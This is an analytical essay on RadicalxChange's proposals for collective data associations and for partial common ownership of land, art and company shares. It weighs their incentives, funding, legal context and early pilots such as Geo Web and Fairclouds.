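A company that sells advertising using data about its users can't do without that data. This gives a data association a stronger bargaining position than a newspaper has, at least against such companies. A company could still withdraw one feature or leave a small market. A federal American law would therefore have a much better chance of working than a law in a single state, though Cochrane and colleagues call for both.

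### Conflicts, money and capture

Two associations may disagree about the same data. Suppose one sibling's association licenses her genetic data to a drug company, while the other sibling's association forbids such use. Henderson and Prewitt would have asked an escrow agent to decide. Under the 2026 brief, the second association could go to court or arbitration if the licence unreasonably impaired its members' rights. Cochrane and colleagues hope this will push associations to agree in advance.

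Much depends on what judges consider unreasonable. A broad interpretation could allow one cautious association to stop medical research that most of the relatives support, while a narrow one could allow companies to go back to buying from whichever association asks for the least.

Associations also have to pay for lawyers and auditors. If the association with 5,000 members, whose data brings in $1,000,000, won them 5% of that revenue, each would get $10 a year. If it then kept a tenth of the payments, it would have $5,000 to run on. A privacy association would find it even harder to collect fees, because non-members would get many of its gains without paying. Cochrane and colleagues suggest membership fees, donations, charges to companies at rates fixed by law, and shares in the value that data creates. Small associations could split the costs by bargaining together. Associations whose members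 own valuable copyrighted work look most likely to support themselves, while those protecting children or privacy would probably depend on donors.

Erichsen and Prewitt recognised in 2020 that bargaining bodies, like governments, could become corrupt. Fiduciary duties don't reliably prevent this. American union officers have owed such duties by statute since 1959, but two former presidents of the United Auto Workers pleaded guilty in 2020 to embezzling from the union. The American subsidiary of the carmaker Fiat Chrysler pleaded guilty the following year over illegal payments to union officials. The 2026 brief would ban companies from controlling an association or offering its representatives benefits, and members could leave a bad association. These rules are sensible, but bans don't always prevent such payments, as the Fiat Chrysler case shows.

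### How similar bodies have fared

Existing data cooperatives show that people will pool their data, but they haven't tested whether pooling gives people power over a company. Stanford HAI's *Data Cooperatives Could Give Us More Power Over Our Data* offers Driver's Seat as a working example. Driver's Seat was an app that let drivers for companies such as Uber and Lyft record their trips and compare earnings, not a ride-hailing platform as Stanford HAI describes it. It planned to sell insights from the pooled data to city agencies and share the proceeds. The app gave drivers useful information about their pay, but Uber and Lyft had no duty to negotiate with Driver's Seat.

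MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, lets members store health data and choose which research projects may use it. It doesn't pay members, which it regards as a safeguard against people selling their privacy. Members govern the cooperative together, but each decides individually whether to join a study. Cochrane and colleagues cite Swiss cooperatives as early versions of the associations they propose. MIDATA is evidence that people can run a trustworthy data cooperative, but negotiating terms with Google is a different task.

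The European Union regulates data intermediaries under its Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023. Henderson and Prewitt criticised the act for treating intermediaries as marketplaces rather than fiduciaries. This was a little unfair, because the act's preamble says that intermediaries serving individuals should have a fiduciary duty to them. A larger gap was that the act didn't require companies to deal with intermediaries. Few organisations registered, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to make registration voluntary and move what remained of the scheme into the Data Act. This supports Prewitt's view that intermediaries need companies that are willing or forced to deal with them. It also suggests that rules meant to make intermediaries trustworthy can discourage people from starting them.

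Authors have won much more money. The Bartz settlement with Anthropic came to roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. As in most class actions, eligible authors were included unless they opted out, so the group did not have to persuade them to join. But the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully purchased books was fair use. The settlement compensated authors for past piracy but gave them no continuing say over how Anthropic trains its models.

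Hollywood's writers came closer to what Prewitt wants. After a 148-day strike in 2023, they won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI and makes studios disclose when material they give writers is AI-generated. The writers had an established union and could stop working. Most people whose data trains a model have neither advantage, and the 2026 brief is an attempt to provide both by law.

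### The claim of political influence

RadicalxChange claims that the Data Freedom Act has "greatly influenced" policy, and cites the EU's Data Union Strategy and a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The official documents give little support for this. The strategy, published by the Commission in November 2025, aims to supply more data for AI, simplify the rules and protect European data abroad. The "union" in its name refers to the European Union. RadicalxChange did send comments to the consultation, but the strategy doesn't give people a collective right to bargain.

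The Senate bill, introduced in July 2025, doesn't either. It would let individuals sue companies that used their personal data or copyrighted work without express prior consent. Prewitt considers this kind of individual right inadequate on its own, though a coalition could make good use of it if members could delegate it.

Advocates of data coalitions may have influenced the EU's Data Governance Act. Its definition of a data cooperative includes negotiating terms for members, and Erichsen and Prewitt saw signs of their side's influence in a leaked draft in 2020. Stanford HAI also reports that advocates took these ideas to policymakers in Europe and the United States. But other groups, including MyData and researchers working on data trusts, were promoting similar ideas at the time, so the resemblance doesn't show who persuaded the European Commission.

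In *A Comment on the Data Act, Europe's Bold Proposal for IoT Regulation*, Hill, Prewitt and Siddarth (2022) found the final Data Governance Act "somewhat disappointing" compared with earlier drafts. They liked the proposed Data Act much better, but called it "only a baby step" towards bodies that would represent people's data interests collectively.

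## Plural property and partial common ownership

A data coalition would bargain with companies over data but leave ownership of everything else unchanged. Prewitt's separate proposals for land, art and company shares would change what an owner gets. RadicalxChange calls such rules plural property because they divide control and value between the holder of an asset and a wider community. Partial common ownership is the version it has worked out in most detail.

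### The trouble with permanent ownership

When new offices, restaurants and subway lines raise the value of the land under a car park in central Manhattan, the owner collects the gain without improving anything. If a builder needs that plot to complete a site, the owner can also hold out for most of the builder's profit, and the building may never go up. According to *In Defense of the Fee Simple*, a law review article that defends ordinary land ownership, the legal scholar Lee Anne Fennell considers such ownership out of date in cities because it gives owners a perpetual veto over a sale.

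Prewitt worries more about power than about lost buildings. He thinks some kinds of property give their owners power that compounds much like a monopoly's, as data does. In 2024 he told the political scientist Margaret Levi on RadicalxChange's podcast that liberal societies should constrain this power as they constrain governments.

Common ownership also has weaknesses. A tenant who may lose a city-owned plot when the lease ends has little reason to build on it, and residents have to trust the city to act for them. Dividing the asset into shares doesn't help much, because somebody still has to make decisions such as where to put a sculpture that a thousand people own. Prewitt would not change parks and other commons that already work well.

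"Monopoly" is too strong a word for most property. Cato Institute's *Radical Markets*, a critical review of Posner and Weyl's book, points out that houses, cars and shares have close substitutes, so their owners have little power over the price. Fennell herself notes that owning something unique gives real leverage only under certain conditions, including that the law lets the owner refuse any offer. The monopoly argument is strongest for land that a particular project needs.

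### How a declared price works

In 1879 Henry George proposed in *Progress and Poverty* to tax the value of land but not the buildings on it. A tax doesn't reduce the supply of land, so in theory it takes the unearned gain without discouraging anyone from building. But assessors have to estimate what the land is worth, and they make mistakes or take bribes. In the 1960s the economist Arnold Harberger suggested that Latin American governments let owners declare the value themselves, publish the figure, and require owners to sell to anyone who bids more.

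In *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly* (2016), Posner and Weyl extended this to radio spectrum, corporations and land, and called it partial common ownership. The published version, *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* (2017), put the right fee for most assets at 5% to 10% a year.

Suppose Maria holds a workshop that is worth $200,000 to her, and the annual fee is 5% of the price she declares. If she declares $200,000, she pays the community $10,000 a year, and anyone can buy the workshop for $200,000. Declaring $150,000 would save her $2,500 a year, but a buyer could then take the workshop for $50,000 less than it is worth to her. On average, she would gain from this only if the chance of a sale during the year were below 5%, because 5% of $50,000 is $2,500. Declaring $250,000 would add $2,500 to her annual fee and bring her a $50,000 profit if somebody bought the workshop, so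 she would gain on average only if the chance of a sale were above 5%.

Call the true value v, the declared price p, the annual fee rate r, and the chance of a sale at that price q(p). Maria wants to maximize

q(p)(p − v) − rp

which is her expected profit from a sale minus the fee. If she declares v, she makes no profit on a sale and the total is −rv. Any other price changes the total by

(p − v)(q(p) − r)

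A higher price makes a sale less likely. So if the community sets r equal to q(v), the chance of a sale at the honest price, pricing above v makes the first bracket positive and the second negative. Pricing below v reverses the signs. The product is negative in both cases, so Maria loses by misstating the value. The derivative at p = v gives the same condition, since it equals q(v) − r, which is zero only when r = q(v).

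Under ordinary ownership, r is zero. Suppose the chance of a sale is 5% at $200,000 and falls by half a percentage point for every $10,000 added to the price. With no fee, Maria does best by asking $250,000, which halves the chance of a sale. With a 5% fee, she does best by asking $200,000.

Prewitt and Henderson (2024), in *PCO*, recommend setting the fee at the asset's turnover rate, the probability that it will change hands in a given period. This gives a typical holder a reason to declare the asset's true value, but it doesn't work for everyone. Someone deeply attached to a house may value it far above what any buyer would offer. The chance of a sale at her true value is close to zero, so a 5% fee pushes her to declare less than the house is worth to her. The incentive to underdeclare is therefore strongest for the holders who would lose most from a forced sale, and underdeclaring exposes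 them to one.

The fee also discourages improvements. If Maria makes the workshop worth $20,000 more, she pays another $1,000 every year. In *Radical Markets*, Posner and Weyl recommend a fee of about 7% for typical assets, which change hands roughly every 14 years, but they also argue that a lower fee can achieve most of the benefit. They calculate that the loss from overpricing grows with the square of the markup. A fee that cuts the markup by a third therefore removes five-ninths of that loss, while doing only a ninth of the full fee's damage to investment.

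### The plan for city land

Prewitt applied the idea to cities in an August 2022 *Noema* essay with Joel Rogers, a professor of law and sociology. *How To Harness Cities' Hidden Public Wealth* starts with land that cities already own and often undervalue. Boston's 2014 accounts, for example, put its real estate at $1.4 billion, when it was worth about $55 billion. The essay proposes that a city move underused land, but not parks, into an urban wealth fund, which would license the land instead of selling it.

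Their licence has no standing declared price. It lasts perhaps six or 12 months and then goes to auction, where the current holder can bid too. The winning bid goes to the outgoing holder, and the fund collects a fee in proportion to the price. Suppose Ali holds the licence and the fee is 5% a year. If Bea outbids him with $120,000, Ali receives $120,000 and Bea owes the fund $6,000 a year. If Ali wins at the same price, he keeps the land and owes only the fee.

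A bid works much like a declared price, because bidding low risks losing the land and bidding high raises the fee. But nobody can force a sale between auctions. Prewitt and Rogers still call this partial common ownership, so the term covers two mechanisms. Prewitt told Levi that the continuous version in *Radical Markets* illustrates the theory well but is impractical, because people need some security to use most things.

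The fee also makes licences cheaper to buy than land. Land that yields $12,000 a year is worth $240,000 at a 5% interest rate. If the holder must also pay a 5% fee, the price falls to $120,000, because interest and fee together come to $12,000. A city that licenses the land gives up half the sale price in return for a fee of $6,000 a year, which rises if the land becomes more valuable. RadicalxChange's *Plural Ownership* acknowledges the initial gap in the city's finances and suggests that philanthropists help fill it.

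The fund could buy and develop more land, pay for public projects that residents choose, or give every resident an equal dividend. Prewitt and Rogers think that if the fund came to own all of a city's land, the dividend might cover most of a typical resident's housing costs, but they offer no calculation.

Prewitt and Henderson also say that nobody would lose financially, because the fund would buy private land on the open market and existing owners might gain from the extra demand. But a market price already includes the value the community created, so the fund would be paying today's owners for it. Higher prices would also hurt people trying to buy their first home. Prewitt and Henderson see little alternative to buying land in the United States, because they doubt that a new property tax could convert private land without triggering the Takings Clause of the Constitution, which requires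 the government to compensate owners for property it takes.

Tom Gihring of Common Ground OR-WA, a group that follows Henry George, replied to Prewitt and Rogers that their plan made sense but might be too extreme for American voters. He wanted a land value tax first, which has the practical advantage that it can apply to private land without the city having to buy it.

### Who receives the fees

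Prewitt and Henderson divide an asset into a temporary licence and a "residual". The licence lets a "steward" use the asset and profit from it. The residual entitles a community to the fees and to some control, such as deciding which uses are acceptable and who may bid. Nobody can sell a residual. The residual for a plot of land might belong to whoever lives nearby at the time, perhaps with a role for the city or for someone who represents the local ecosystem.

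In the interview with Levi, Prewitt gave the example of young artists who jointly hold the residual in all their works. If one of them becomes famous, they all share the income, which he compared to social insurance. He would let the group decide whether members' children inherit a place in it.

The residual is close to his view that people should govern data together instead of owning it, and it raises the same question of who belongs to the group. A shop's neighbours, its customers and the rest of the city all help to make its site valuable. Prewitt and Henderson suggest that a court, an administrator or a vote could settle membership, with help from AI, but they don't give a test for deciding between rival claims. If only the immediate neighbours shared the fees, rich districts would keep the income from their expensive land.

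### Trials so far

The Geo Web, a registry of digital land that opened in January 2023, has put declared prices into practice. The holder of a parcel decides what augmented-reality content, such as a virtual sculpture, Geo Web users see at that location, but gets no rights over the physical ground.

In an example from Geo Web's *Partial Common Ownership*, Alice declares a price of 1 ether, Ethereum's currency, for her parcel and pays 10% of that price a year. When Bob bids 1.5 ether, she has seven days to sell to him for 1 ether or refuse and pay a penalty of 0.15 ether. This protects Alice from suddenly losing her parcel, but it weakens her incentive to declare an honest price. If the parcel is worth 1.5 ether to her, declaring 1 saves her 0.05 ether a year, so she gains if no bid arrives for more than three years.

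Soon after the launch, co-founder Graven Prest reported 45 claimed parcels and about 0.63 ether in revenue, and proposed 2,000 parcels as a milestone for a grant. Optimism's *Geo Web*, a later profile of the project, gives 310 land claims and 4 ether for public goods. According to Geo Web's *Network Funds Allocation* (2024), only 2 of the 4 ether came from the land market, and the team added the rest from grants. The land market's share was worth less than $4,000 at the time. About 61% of the 4 ether went back to the Geo Web's own contributors and security programme.

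The project shows that software can collect the fees, and people claimed a few hundred parcels. But the figures count these claims, not sales between holders, so they provide little evidence about whether forced sales put assets to better use.

The art projects are a weaker test of the pricing rule. Serpentine Arts Technologies (2025) describes part of Tomás Saraceno's exhibition *Web(s) of Life* in London as its first public experiment with partial common ownership. The related project Fairclouds collects drawings of clouds, starting with some by children from Salinas Grandes, a region of Argentina where Indigenous communities oppose lithium mining. Supporters buy one-year licences to show and reproduce the drawings. The communities receive 90% of the price, and holders can renew at half the new public price (Fairclouds, *What is a Cloudsteward Licence?*).

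However, according to Fairclouds' *Glossary*, the project's organisers and the communities set that price themselves. Buyers don't have to outbid each other, because there is no auction and several people can license the same cloud. Fairclouds tests whether people will keep paying a community for temporary rights. Studio Tomás Saraceno says more than 5,000 people have contributed drawings, but contributing a drawing does not mean buying a licence. RadicalxChange's *Partial Common Ownership for Serpentine Arts Technologies* lists a working prototype, a pilot and a network of supporters among the results, but gives no sales or income figures.

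The partners also built a general system for artists and released it on a blockchain test network in August 2024, according to Future Art Ecosystems' *Partial Common Ownership*. RadicalxChange concedes that real-world pilots "remain limited", but reports that some cities and community land groups are considering licences for shopfronts and permits.

### Homes, wealth and investment

The Cato Institute's reviewer called it "horrific" to make people sell their homes to anyone who meets the declared price. Prewitt accepts that homes are probably the last place to try the system, and would start with commercial property or loans. But on RadicalxChange's podcast he called this a pragmatic choice, and said he still thinks the system shares power better even where people have strong emotional ties. Periodic auctions only partly answer the objection, since a family with a 12-month licence would risk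 losing its home every year. A 30-year licence would give the family security but also restore much of the owner's power to hold out.

Rich buyers have an advantage. Kevin Seagraves, who runs a lending project, argued on the same podcast that declared prices would let wealthy people in Rio de Janeiro buy the hillsides with the best views, where poor people live. Prewitt replied, "That actually sounds like a bad thing to me." He granted that valuable assets would often go to wealthier people, but said that other assets would leave wealthy owners who do nothing with them and that the fees would mostly benefit people who aren't wealthy.

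Whether that compensates the people on the hillside depends on who receives the fees. Even before a buyer arrives, a family that values its home at $200,000 owes $10,000 a year at a 5% fee, whatever it earns. If it can't afford that, it has to declare a lower price, and a richer buyer can then take the home for less than it is worth to the family.

Prewitt and Henderson say the main weakness of the idea is that its auctions use ordinary money. They would eventually restrict some auctions to members of a community, who would bid in a local currency. This could keep out wealthy outsiders, but fewer bidders would also make it easier for a holder to keep an asset cheaply.

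Holders may not know what price to declare, either. Marginal Revolution's *Should we move to self-assessed property taxation?* (2017) describes the gap between what people would accept for something they own and what they would pay to get it. A woman might refuse $250,000 for a house she wouldn't buy for more than $200,000, and it isn't clear which figure is her true value. Assets that belong together are even harder to price, because a shop may be worth little without its loading yard. Prewitt thinks communities should decide collectively when holders can combine or divide licences.

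Weyl and Zhang (2022), in *Depreciating Licenses*, confirm that long licences keep assets from people who could use them better, while short ones discourage investment. They propose instead that a fixed share of the licence revert to the public at each auction. If the share is 10% and the winning bid is $100,000, a current holder who is outbid receives $90,000, and one who wins pays $10,000 to keep the licence.

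RadicalxChange suggests licences of six to 24 months with modest fees, and would let outgoing holders keep the auction price. Keeping the price rewards holders for improvements that other bidders want, such as a new roof, but less so for a specialised kitchen that only one restaurant can use or a building that takes three years to finish.

### Data and AI companies

Prewitt and Henderson extend the idea to data. They suggest that people with rights in data or intellectual property pool those rights, then license others to query the information or train AI models on it. They also think AI's tendency to concentrate power makes reforming ownership more urgent.

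Data doesn't fit this system well, however. RadicalxChange recommends it for assets where exclusive use creates value, but many companies can train on the same data at once. A company also can't easily hand back what its model has learned when the licence ends.

Prewitt and Henderson would also split company shares into temporary licences and a residual. Licence holders could hire and fire managers, while employees, community members and investors would share the residual, which would carry the power to change the company's charter. This could in principle apply to AI companies, but Prewitt and Henderson don't single them out or mention computing power.
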